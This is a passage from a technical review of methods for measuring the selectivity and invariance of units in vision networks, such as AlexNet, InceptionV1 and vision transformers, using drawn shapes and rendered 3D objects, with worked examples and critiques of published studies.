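Their alternative uses the activations themselves. They arrange them in a table with a row for each object and a column for each transformation, then divide the average variance along the rows by the average variance down the columns:

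$$\mathrm{NV}=\frac{\text{mean variance across transformations of one object}}{\text{mean variance across objects under one transformation}}$$

An NV of zero means perfect invariance. Suppose three views of a dog give responses of 8, 7 and 6, and the same views of a mug give 1, 1 and 1. The row variances (across views) are 1 and 0, so the numerator is their mean, 0.5. The column variances (across objects) are 24.5, 18 and 12.5, which average 18.3, so NV is about 0.03. If the mug gives 7, 6 and 5 instead, the dog's curve stays the same but NV rises to 2, because changing the view now affects the response more than changing the object.

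Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, keep selectivity and invariance apart. They fill a grid with a unit's average activation $a_{ij}$ for each category $i$ and viewpoint $j$, subtract the smallest entry and divide by the largest, so that the grid runs from 0 to 1. The preferred category $i^*$ is the row with the highest average. Writing $\hat a$ for that average and $\bar a$ for the average of all other rows, they define

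$$S_c=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I_v=1-\big(\max_j a_{i^*j}-\min_j a_{i^*j}\big)$$

$S_c$ is selectivity for category and $I_v$ is invariance to viewpoint. Swapping rows and columns gives selectivity for viewpoint and invariance to category. If a unit is more selective for category than for viewpoint, its specialization score is $\sqrt{S_c I_v}$. Otherwise, the score uses the swapped pair. Madan and colleagues used this score to relate the specialization of units to how well a network handles combinations of category and viewpoint missing from its training.

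Suppose a unit gives 9 for a dog from the front, 6 for a dog from the side, 3 for a cat from the front and 1 for a cat from the side. After normalisation these become 1, 0.625, 0.25 and 0. Then $S_c=(0.8125-0.125)/(0.8125+0.125)=0.73$, $I_v=0.625$, and the specialization score is 0.68. Adding 100 to every activation leaves the normalised grid and all the scores unchanged, even though the unit's response now varies by only about 7% of its maximum. Because the scores describe the pattern of a unit's responses but not their strength, it is useful to report the raw range next to them.

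Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues score selectivity without a sweep. They drew 500 pictures of simple shapes, took the 30 that activated a neuron most, and counted how often each of 16 properties appeared in them (five shapes, six colours and five positions). If $a_i$ is property $i$'s share of the total count, the score is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$, and a low value indicates a selective neuron.

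Every shape also has a colour and a position, so no neuron can have only one property in its top images. If each of those images contains a single object, a perfect detector of red has an entropy of about 2.17 (using natural logarithms), not far below the 2.77 of a neuron with no preference. A neuron that responds only to red squares in the centre has an entropy of 1.10. Ranking by entropy therefore favours neurons that prefer several properties at once. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that many of the low-entropy neurons they selected responded to several properties, which they took as evidence that single neurons encode multiple concepts. This selection could account for part of the result.

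### Dividing the variance between factors

All these scores treat one factor at a time or average over the rest. To see how to measure an interaction, take an invented unit with two poses and two kinds of light:

| | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Profile | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Starting from frontal/day, the pose sweep changes the response by 2 − 8 = −6, and the light sweep changes it by 4 − 8 = −4. If the two effects were additive, the response to profile/night would be 8 − 6 − 4 = −2. The actual response is 4, so the interaction is 4 − (−2) = 6.

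Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, split the responses of whole layers into a part for each factor and a remainder. The same split works for one unit. Each response is the overall average $\mu$, plus a pose effect $\alpha_i$, plus a light effect $\beta_j$, plus what is left over:

$$r_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

The overall average is 4.5. The frontal average is 1.5 above it and the profile average 1.5 below, so the variance due to pose is 1.5² = 2.25. The day and night averages lie 0.5 above and below, which gives 0.5² = 0.25 for light. For frontal/day the remainder is 8 − 4.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5. The other three remainders are −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, so the interaction contributes 2.25. When every combination appears equally often, the parts add up exactly:

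$$\underbrace{4.75}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{2.25}_{\text{pose, 47\%}}+\underbrace{0.25}_{\text{light, 5\%}}+\underbrace{2.25}_{\text{interaction, 47\%}}$$

Light matters to this unit despite its 5% share. Nightfall lowers the frontal response by 4 and raises the profile response by 2, and these changes partly cancel in the average. Reporting only the shares for pose and light would omit almost half of the variation in the unit's responses.

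Some interactions are less interesting because they disappear on a logarithmic scale. If the responses were 8 (frontal/day), 2 (profile/day), 4 (frontal/night) and 1 (profile/night), night would halve the response to each pose. Adding the sweeps would still predict −2 instead of 1 for profile/night, and the interaction would account for 8% of the variance. The first unit has an interaction on either scale, since no single multiplier turns both 8 and 2 into 4.

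With more factors, the remainder contains every interaction among them. With several assets, one can treat the asset as another factor, as Aubry and Russell did with what they call "style". The remainder then includes any difference between individual dogs in how the unit's response changes as the dog turns.

### Flat curves

The formulas differ in how they handle a unit that never responds:

| Measure | Result for a unit that always gives 0 |
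|---|---|
| Half-height bandwidth | no peak, so undefined |
| Tuning depth | 0/0 |
| Firing-rate score (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1 out of 100 |
| Variance ratio (Quiroga and colleagues) | 0/0, which they replace with 1 |
| Grid scores (Madan and colleagues) | 0/0 during normalisation |
| Shares of variance | 0/0 |

Adding a tiny number to the denominator is a common way to avoid dividing by zero. In the grid method, this gives a silent unit a grid of zeros, which has a perfect invariance of 1. The unit's selectivity and specialization score are both 0, but ranking units by invariance alone would put it at the top. Tripp avoids this problem by plotting only units whose peak response exceeds 2. The right cutoff depends on the network and layer.

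A unit that fails the cutoff may still be useful to the network. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues note that their unselective neurons may prefer something their coloured shapes did not include. Similarly, a unit that does not respond to rendered dogs may respond to something else, so "untested" describes it better than "invariant" or "dead".

A poor baseline can hide a unit's sensitivity to pose. For the invented unit above, a pose sweep gives 4 and 4 at night but 8 and 2 by day. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore first search for the grating that drives a unit most strongly, then vary one property at a time from there. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* likewise measures the effect of contrast at each unit's preferred orientation and stripe spacing.

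Choosing the best baseline introduces a bias, because the best of many noisy or irregular curves tends to look selective. For each unit, Mohan and colleagues use whichever of five stripe spacings makes it appear most selective for orientation. To compensate, they also take the best of five in each shuffled version, and count a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions appear at least as selective. Even so, about 100 of 2,048 features would pass by chance if none had a real preference. With renders, one can choose the baseline using half of the assets and measure the curve on the other half.

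### Step sizes and numbers of objects

Changes in pose and texture have no common unit, so a unit's sensitivity to one can't be directly compared with its sensitivity to the other. If its response changes by 10% when the object turns by 10° and by 40% when fur becomes plastic, it isn't necessarily more sensitive to texture than to pose. Textures also have no natural order, so a half-height bandwidth for texture is meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues require the size of a transformation to reflect how different the result is in meaning, but they leave it to the experimenter to find such a scale. In one of their tests, they measure all transformations in video frames, at sixty frames per second, which gives them a common unit but makes the outcome depend on how fast the camera moved.

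Even for a single factor, the invariance score depends on the range tested. If invariance is one minus the difbetween the highest and lowest responses, a Gaussian tuning curve with σ = 29°, a peak of 1 and a baseline of 0 scores 0.87 over ±15° but only 0.01 over ±90°. Shares of variance also depend on the range tested. Aubry and Russell found that sampling the angles and light positions more densely did not change their results, but a denser grid covers the same range. Comparing the unit with others in its layer on the same images at least shows whether it is unusually sensitive to that texture or that turn.

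A large number of images can also make a tuning curve look more precise than it is. Thirteen views of each of four dogs make 52 images, but the average at each angle comes from only four dogs. If responses at a given angle vary between dogs with a standard deviation of 3, that average has a standard error of 3/√4 = 1.5, which could easily shift the peak. Using a hundred dogs would reduce the error to 0.3, whereas rendering more angles would not reduce it. Each of Tripp's curves for rotation in depth comes from a single 3D model, while Aubry and Russell had from 191 (toilets) to 1,261 (chairs) models per class. Error bars on a curve should come from resampling whole objects instead of single images.

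Averaging across dogs can also widen the curve. If each dog produces a bell-shaped curve with σ = 29°, but the preferred angle varies between dogs with a standard deviation of 30°, the average curve has σ = √(29² + 30²) ≈ 42°. The unit then looks more tolerant of rotation than it is for any single dog. Plotting each dog's curve along with the average shows this.

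## What drawn shapes and rendered objects have shown about single units

Most of the studies described here date from 2016 to 2021 and used image classifiers from 2012 to 2014, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and InceptionV1. Those networks are now mainly of historical interest, and findings about their layers may not hold for current models. The experiments are still useful because they show which conclusions a sweep can support. Since 2024, a few researchers have run similar tests on sparse-autoencoder features and vision transformers, mostly with flat drawings.

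### Closed outlines in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave AlexNet the same test that Pasupathy and Connor had given V4 neurons in monkeys. They drew 51 closed shapes in white on black, each at up to eight rotations, which made 362 images. AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, but the vast majority are copies of the same filters at different positions. Pospisil and colleagues tested one copy of each, 22,096 units in all. Of these, 13% responded to none of the shapes and 7% to only one.

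They then fitted each unit's responses with a model that has two bell curves, one for the curvature of a piece of outline and one for its direction from the centre of the shape. The best-matching piece determines the predicted response:

$$\hat r = k\,\max_j\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_j-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{(a_j-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

Here $c_j$ is the curvature at point $j$ of the outline, negative for dents and close to 1 for sharp corners, and $a_j$ is the direction of that point from the centre. The fitted parameters are the curvature $\mu_c$ and direction $\mu_a$ that give the strongest response, the two widths, and the overall scale $k$.

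The model that best fit unit 113 in the second convolutional layer was tuned to a sharp corner pointing to the upper left. Its predictions correlated with the unit's responses at 0.78, accounting for about 61% of the variance. All eight shapes that produced the unit's highest responses had such a corner, and none of the eight that produced its lowest responses did.

From AlexNet's second layer onwards, the median correlation was somewhat higher than for V4 neurons. But a neuron's response varies from trial to trial, which lowers its correlation with any model. After a correction for this noise, the V4 neurons had a higher median than any AlexNet layer.

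Pospisil and colleagues also ran two controls. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model doesn't fit arbitrary responses well. When they replaced AlexNet's weights with random numbers, no unit reached the highest correlations seen in the trained network, but about 14% still exceeded 0.5. Those units had learned nothing about curves, so a correlation of 0.5 is poor evidence that a unit has learned to detect them.

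Next they moved the shapes. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left, unit 113's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but it responded to different shapes, and the correlation with its original responses was close to zero. Units in deeper layers were much more consistent, and in the last four layers the median consistency roughly matched or exceeded that of V4 neurons.

Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere by design, but the design alone doesn't explain this consistency. The network with random weights has the same design, yet its units in the last three layers very rarely reached the trained network's median. In a comment published with *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, a reviewer calls the consistency unsurprising because of the design.

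### Does a good curvature fit show that a unit detects curvature?

Pospisil and colleagues checked their best candidates on 50,000 photographs. They took the ten units from each of seven layers that combined a good curvature fit with consistent responses across positions. They then traced each unit's strongest responses back through the network to find the parts of the photographs that had caused them.

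In the second layer, these units responded to lines and textures. Unit 113 responded most to lines at one orientation, whether or not they were part of an object's edge. Another unit in that layer responded as strongly to a bedspread and the cushion of a rocking chair as to any object's outline.

A line detector can be mistaken for a corner detector because of how the shapes are built. A teardrop pointing to the upper left has two long edges running that way, while a circle has only short stretches of outline at that angle. If a unit responds to a diagonal line slightly above and left of the image's centre, a centred teardrop covers that spot with its tail only when it points to the upper left, so the curvature model fits well. If all the shapes move 13 pixels, other parts of them land on that spot and the unit's ranking of the shapes changes, as happened with unit 113.

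Units in the third to fifth layers looked more like outline detectors. One responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to the tops of white dogs' heads. A third responded to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Several responded to whole circles, including one that responded mainly to vehicle wheels. Pospisil and colleagues judged these patterns by eye. They also assumed that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that respond to dark objects.

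The shapes differed only in outline, so the experiment could not reveal the effect of other properties. For example, Entezari and Bair (2019) report that some monkey V4 neurons that researchers had believed were tuned to the shape of an object's boundary responded most selectively to a medium amount of blur, which a set of crisp white shapes would not have revealed.

For each of 109 V4 neurons, Pospisil and colleagues compared the curvature model with the best-matching AlexNet unit. The curvature model predicted responses better for 56 neurons and the AlexNet unit for 53, but the difference was significant for only 21. The curvature model starts from a list of curvatures and directions, while the AlexNet unit starts from pixels. If both predict a neuron's responses equally well, a good fit to the curvature model can't show that the neuron computes curvature.

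### Drawn curves in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to detect curves at a different orientation. They compared curves with the shapes most likely to be confused with them. They used a program to draw curves of varying orientation and radius. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made little difference.

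A unit that responds to a curve might respond to any line with the right slope. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The responses formed two narrow bands, each where one side of the angle lined up with the unit's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the angle most similar to a curve. As the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the peak response rose each time. The units therefore respond somewhat to straight lines but more strongly to smooth arcs. The researchers note that they could not draw every possible shape.

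Cammarata and colleagues also examined one of the ten units, 3b:379, on photographs. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so top images alone could have suggested a clock detector. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses came almost entirely from curves but were rare, so the team weighted each response by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors, such as faint curves that the labeller missed, and to noisy images that made the unit misfire. This explanation may be right, but the team's claim that the unit has no meaningful second function depends on it.

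In the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or radius also moved the units' responses by several standard deviations. A sweep in steps of 15° would miss these jumps, and fitting a bell curve or averaging neighbouring points would hide them.

The same team found support for the curve-detector interpretation in the network's weights in *Curve Circuits*. They worked out how earlier units combine to detect a curve, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The handmade units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations roughly as the real ones did. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the handmade units start from pixels and use a mechanism the researchers understand.

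In the next layer, 4a, drawn curves were misleading about unit 4a:406. It appeared to detect curves that face upwards, but it also responded at two other angles, which was unexplained. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues call it a detector of tilted 3D circles. A rendered cup would be a better test than a drawn arc, because the experimenter could tilt it and check whether the response follows the rim.

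*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, from the same series of articles, describes units in InceptionV1 that often respond at the edges of objects, where a detailed surface meets a blurry background. They also respond to drawings with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, even without an object, so they are not boundary detectors.

### The same curves on sparse-autoencoder features

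At some curve orientations, none of the ten curve units responds strongly. Layer 3b also contains "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. Both the gaps and the double curve units could occur if the network stores curve detectors as combinations of units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) tested this idea by training sparse autoencoders on the network's activity for ImageNet photographs and repeating the drawn-curve sweep on the resulting features.

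Some autoencoder features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations that the known units didn't cover. One double-curve unit split mainly into three features, two that responded to single curves and one that still responded to double curves. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a flaw of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's training includes a penalty that keeps most features inactive, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

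This result supports Gorton's explanation but shows that the features depend on a setting chosen by the researcher, so a tuning curve for such a feature describes both the network and the autoencoder. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic survey. The autoencoder for layer 3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features are spread across several branches, so this autoencoder probably missed some.

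### Gratings and coloured shapes in transformers

Few sweeps appear to have been run on the units of vision transformers. In the most thorough recent one, Mohan and colleagues used 720 drawn gratings, which covered every combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe spacings. They tested sparse-autoencoder features at nine depths in transformers trained in five different ways, such as classifying photographs, matching them to captions or filling in hidden patches.

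In all of these models, the share of orientation-selective features was highest in the early layers. Their tuning curves mostly had half-widths of 15° to 40°, similar to those of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey cortex. Training method mattered more than model size. A model trained to fill in hidden patches kept the most selective features in its deep layers, while one trained to predict an image piece by piece lost them earliest.

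Mohan and colleagues also followed the MLP neurons of one CLIP-style model through its training. Training increased the number of orientation-selective neurons in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep layers. In the deep layers, random weights had produced much of the selectivity, and training removed it. As with Pospisil and colleagues' 14%, a unit's tuning isn't necessarily learned, and only comparison with an untrained copy of the network can show whether it was. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings don't capture how these models process orientation in natural scenes.

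The grating sweeps in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* cover 108 units, but these units come from models of the mouse visual cortex, so the results provide little evidence about general-purpose vision models.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues hoped to explain why CLIP sometimes confuses a red square with a red circle. They used entropy to rank 24,576 neurons, 1,024 from each of the model's 24 blocks. Each of their 500 drawings contained one to five coloured shapes.

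One of the selective neurons, number 563 in block 16, seemed to respond to circles, squares and the colour pink. Its activation maps were high for images with circles, squares, pink or red, and low for an image with only a triangle.

The drawings combined shapes, colours and positions at random, so they don't form a sweep. The neuron might respond to anything pink and to any circle, or only to pink circles and pink squares. Counting properties in the top images can't distinguish these two kinds of tuning. A full factorial set with one object per image would need 5 shapes × 6 colours × 5 positions = 150 drawings, fewer than a third as many as in the random set. It would show directly how much of the neuron's response depends on shape, on colour and on their interaction.

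Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried to link neurons that prefer several properties to the model's mistakes. For each pair of properties, they calculated a superposition score over the 1,000 most selective neurons:

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_i\frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_j a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

Here $a^{(i)}_{f}$ is property $f$'s share of the counts for neuron $i$. Pairs with higher scores tended to be closer together in CLIP's output, and images containing them were easier to confuse. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe the correlation as weak.

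A more basic problem is that the score doesn't show whether the same neurons respond to both properties. A neuron's shares add up to 1, so the denominator is always 1, and the score is the total share of the first property plus the total share of the second. Suppose half of the neurons have a share of 0.4 for red and 0 for square, and the other half have the reverse. The score is 0.4 per neuron, although no neuron combines the two. If every neuron has a share of 0.2 for each, the score is again 0.4 per neuron. A high score shows only that both properties are common in the neurons' top images.

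### Objects that turn

Tripp studied rotation in depth, which can't be tested with flat drawings. Using a wire, a scooter and a head, Tripp plotted the responses of ten units from each of the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 as each object rotated.

Most of the curves were broad and had several peaks, for both the wire and the more familiar scooter. Tripp contrasts these curves with those of IT neurons, which often have one narrow, bell-shaped peak. The closest match was in AlexNet's third-last layer, where several units had narrow curves for the wire, but with two peaks instead of one.

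Tripp suggests that the two peaks come from training on mirrored photographs, which leads a network to respond similarly to an image and its mirror image. From a distance, the outline of a wire seen from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front. A unit that responds to the wire at angle θ, and equally to mirror images, should respond again at θ + 180°. A head has matching left and right sides, so its view at −θ is the mirror image of its view at θ. A scooter also has roughly matching sides, and a unit that responds only to its outline could have four peaks, at θ, −θ, 180° + θ and 180° − θ. This may explain some of the irregular curves.

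*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024) supports the role of symmetry by measuring how similarly AlexNet's units respond to mirrored views of 3D objects, using an index averaged within each layer. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, which have one plane of symmetry, the index is below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer. Cars and boats have roughly matching front and back halves as well as matching sides, and their index is high from the first layer. A unit may therefore respond equally to both profiles of a head more because the head is symmetric than because the network treats faces specially.

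The networks resembled IT more closely in their responses to heads. As in the monkeys' face areas, some units responded most to the front of the head and others about equally to both profiles, though the networks' tuning curves were somewhat broader. The difference between responses to front and profile was smallest in AlexNet's output layer and, in monkeys, in the most anterior area Tripp used for comparison. Size tuning was also similar, with a typical bandwidth of about 1 octave in AlexNet and 1.5 in monkeys. Hiding part of a shape affected the networks much more than IT. With half of the shape covered, units in VGG-16's second-to-last layer responded weakly and about equally to all shapes.

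The wire comparison has three weaknesses. First, Tripp took the first ten units in each layer whose response exceeded 2, out of 1,000 to 4,096 units. Ten curves can show that a type of tuning occurs, but they are too few to estimate how common it is. Second, Tripp writes that most IT neurons responded to such wires with narrow bell curves, but Logothetis and colleagues found only 61 view-tuned cells among 796. Third, their monkeys had spent months learning the objects, while AlexNet and VGG-16 had never processed a bent wire. A fairer comparison would first train a network to recognise the wires.

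### Solid shapes and their flat copies

In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) used renders to test whether units respond to solid shape or only to outlines. They generated smooth, branching objects and used an algorithm to evolve the ones that drove each unit most strongly. They then showed some of the most effective objects in four versions with the same outline: solid with a matte surface, solid with a polished surface, flat and bright, and flat and dark.

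The solid preference of a unit compares its summed responses to the solid and flat versions:

$$SP=\frac{\sum_i r_{\text{solid},i}-\sum_i r_{\text{flat},i}}{\max\left(\sum_i r_{\text{solid},i},\ \sum_i r_{\text{flat},i}\right)}$$

The preference index runs from −1 for a unit that responds only to flat shapes to 1 for a unit that responds only to solid ones. Among 143 V4 neurons, 94 had a positive value. Srinath and colleagues then tested 376 units in AlexNet's third layer, which contained the units that correlated best with the V4 neurons. The distribution was similar, and the average preference was slight: the mean was 0.15, the value for a unit that responds to flat shapes 85% as strongly as to solid ones. Some units were far more selective, including one that responded almost exclusively to solid shapes.

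Shading might account for some of this preference. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light and dims with the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces. Srinath and colleagues always put the light in the viewer's direction, so every rounded limb was bright along its middle and darker towards both edges. A unit that detects bright ridges would respond more to the solid versions and might look tuned to the orientation and thickness of a limb, even if it represented nothing about depth.

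For V4, Srinath and colleagues ran several controls against explanations of this kind. When they varied the contrast, the average preference of 11 solid-preferring neurons fell from 0.46 to 0.26. They also used pairs of random-dot images whose shape appears only when each eye receives a different image, and 11 neurons still responded more to solid shapes on average. When they made the objects look like glass or chrome, which removes ordinary shading, 20 of 25 neurons still responded more to the best shape than to the worst.

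These controls come from the monkey experiments. The random-dot test would not work on AlexNet, which takes a single image and so can't combine two views, but the glass and chrome objects would. An even simpler test is to move the light so that the bright stripe on a limb shifts to one side. A unit that responds to the limb's solid shape should still prefer the same limb, while a unit that responds to the stripe should change its preference.

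The evolved objects also started out as solids, and the flat versions copied their outlines, which could favour solid shapes. Such a bias is less likely for V4, because a fixed set of L- and C-shaped objects gave a similar mix of solid and flat preferences in monkeys.

### Category units and viewpoint units

Madan and colleagues trained their own networks, so they knew which objects and views each one had processed. Their main dataset has 15,000 photorealistic renders of five car models, with varied streets, lighting, colours and obstacles. They divided the viewing angles from 0° to 90° into five bins, which gives 25 combinations of car and view. They held out five combinations, in which each car and each view appeared once, and trained convolutional networks on some of the other twenty to name both the car and the view.

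When the training images covered more combinations, the networks did better on the held-out combinations, even though the total number of images stayed the same. Two separate networks, one for the car and one for the view, also did much better on the held-out combinations than a single network with two outputs. Doubling the single network's width did not eliminate the difference.

With more combinations, the median specialization score of units in the last convolutional layer also rose, meaning that units became more selective for the car and less sensitive to the view, or the reverse. Scores were higher in the separate networks than in the single network, where about half of the units counted as category units and half as viewpoint units. That split alone is little evidence of specialization, because the method assigns every unit to one group or the other, however weakly tuned. Networks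 trained on photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable gave consistent results, so the pattern isn't limited to renders.

Madan and colleagues conclude that specialized units help a network recognise new combinations. This is plausible, but part of the correlation between specialization and accuracy on new combinations comes from how they measure specialization. They calculate the score from a grid of every combination of car and view, including the one view of each car that was held out from training. If a category unit's response drops only on that view, its invariance score falls and the network is more likely to name the car wrongly. Calculating the score from only the training combinations would avoid this overlap.

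Greater variety in training could also improve both specialization and accuracy without one causing the other. To test whether specialized units cause the improvement, one could compare the effect of silencing the most specialized units with that of silencing an equal number of less specialized units with similar activity. If Madan and colleagues are right, silencing the most specialized units should reduce accuracy on new combinations more.

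### Unfamiliar objects and a unit's normal role

White teardrops and bent wires are unlike the photographs most of these networks were trained on. A tuning curve measured with these shapes correctly describes how a unit responds to them, but the unit may have a different role when the network processes photographs.

In AlexNet, the gap between responses to drawn shapes and responses to photographs grows with depth. In the convolutional layers, Pospisil and colleagues' shapes produced about as wide a range of responses as photographs did, but from the first fully connected layer onwards, the range was only a third to a half as wide. For the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times in the output layer.

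The shapes were still informative about the output layer, where each unit stands for a known category. The "red wolf" unit responded most to shapes with a dent between two upward points, which resemble a pair of ears. The "ping-pong ball" and "bathing cap" units responded most to shapes with rounded tops. Each unit's tuning matched one property of its category, but that property alone produced only a weak response. Without knowing the category, a researcher might have called the wolf unit a detector of such dents and missed most of what drives it.

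Very strong responses can also mislead. A drawn curve may raise a unit's response by 24 standard deviations, but clear curves are rare in photographs, so the unit is inactive or responds weakly most of the time. Its influence on the network depends on how later layers use those weak responses, which no parameter sweep can measure.

Madan and colleagues avoided unfamiliar objects by testing networks on the same cars they had been trained on. But a network trained on five cars may have little in common with one trained on millions of varied photographs. Researchers studying a large model trained by someone else have to choose test objects without knowing which ones it learned, though they can at least include some from categories the model handles well, as Tripp did with the scooter.

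## What rendered scenes have shown about whole models

A render passes through every layer of a network, so an experimenter who records one unit can also save the model's final output without running the model again. This output is a list of class scores for a classifier, and for a model such as CLIP it is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the model compares with the embedding of a caption. A plot of accuracy against an object's angle is a kind of tuning curve for the whole model.

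### What outputs reveal about units

A classifier names an object correctly only if the right class has the highest score. Suppose the score for "Labrador" falls from 12 to 9 as the dog turns, and the runner-up is "sea lion" with 8. The label is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change. If the dog then moves to a beach and "sea lion" rises to 9.5, the label becomes wrong even though the score for "Labrador" is still 9.

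Recording the scores themselves solves this problem but still doesn't identify the units responsible. In most classifiers, the score for class $y$ is a weighted sum of the activations $h_i$ in the layer before it:

$$s_y=b_y+\sum_i w_{yi}\,h_i$$

A drop of 3 in the score might come from one snout unit that has stopped responding, from 300 units that each contribute 0.01 less, or from a unit with a negative weight that has started to respond. To find out which, the experimenter has to record the units' responses to the same renders, then silence the likely ones and check whether the score changes.

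As with the residual stream, the choice of axes doesn't affect most measures of an embedding, because they depend only on lengths and angles. Two models could therefore get identical results on such a measure even if their units were completely different.

### Accuracy by factor in PUG: ImageNet

For each factor in PUG: ImageNet, the PUG team averaged a model's accuracy over all the values in the sweep. These are some of the 2023 results, in per cent:

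| Model | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

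ResNet50 is a convolutional network and the others are transformers. Yaw is rotation about a vertical axis, and roll tips the object over.

Much of the 43-point gap between ResNet50's 81.5% accuracy and its 38.1% when the camera turns probably comes from something the camera and size sweeps share, such as the 3D models or the bare salt flat, because accuracy is just as low when only the object's size changes. Isolating the effect of turning the camera requires the accuracy on the baseline scene, which these averages don't give.

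Comparing sweeps set on the same salt flat is safer. ResNet50 recognised 38.0% of objects turned about the vertical axis (yaw) and 22.9% of objects tipped over (roll). The yaw sweep has a small advantage, because one of its six angles is 0° and the roll sweep starts at 45°. Even if ResNet50 had recognised every object at 0°, its average for the other five yaw angles would be (6 × 38.0 − 100)/5 = 25.6%, still above 22.9%. The 13.6% for light can't be compared this way, because those images use coloured lights in an opera house.

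*PUG* checked whether the renders themselves caused the errors by looking at each class separately. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got at least one image right in 148 of the 151 classes. *PUG* therefore assumes that the failures in those 148 classes are probably due to changes in factors such as pose and background. One correct image is weak evidence, since most classes have hundreds of images and the model could get one right by luck. ResNet-101 was right on 100% of soccer balls, 16% of cats and 6% of jeeps. Unrepresentative 3D models, or confusion between jeeps and similar vehicles, could explain the low figures as easily as pose or background.

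Accuracy on ImageNet photographs predicted these results poorly. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet beat Swin on the photographs, 84.3% to 83.6%, but did worse in every sweep. Across models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy in a sweep ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll, and none was statistically significant. The reported p-values match a calculation with only nine models, in which a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

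### Following up a failure with 3DB

Averages like these show where a model does badly but not why. Leclerc and colleagues looked for reasons in their 2021 case studies of ResNet-18, a small classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings, from many angles and distances. ResNet-18 did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where people use mugs. The best backgrounds tended to be plain, and accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. In one pavement scene, the second most common answer was "traffic light", although the scene didn't contain one.

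Object size and background also interacted. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one well-lit mountain scene. Varying size and background separately could have missed this.

To test the effect of texture, Leclerc and colleagues covered objects such as a teapot and a banana in seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. They started from images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and accuracy on these fell by 90–95% whichever skin they used. The new label matched the skin more often than the object, except for the pitcher, which ResNet-18 most often labeled a vase. They suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to learn their shape.

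Putting an animal skin on an object such as a teapot removes its normal surface, which should lower the score for the right class, and adds evidence for another class, such as "zebra". The textures in PUG: ImageNet, which include plain colours, grass and sky, mostly just remove the normal surface. They had a much milder effect than the animal skins did. ResNet50's accuracy was 27.0% in the texture sweep and 35.7% in the size sweep. The animal-skin and PUG experiments used different networks and objects, so this comparison is only suggestive. Logging the scores for "teapot" and "zebra" separately would show how much each effect contributes.

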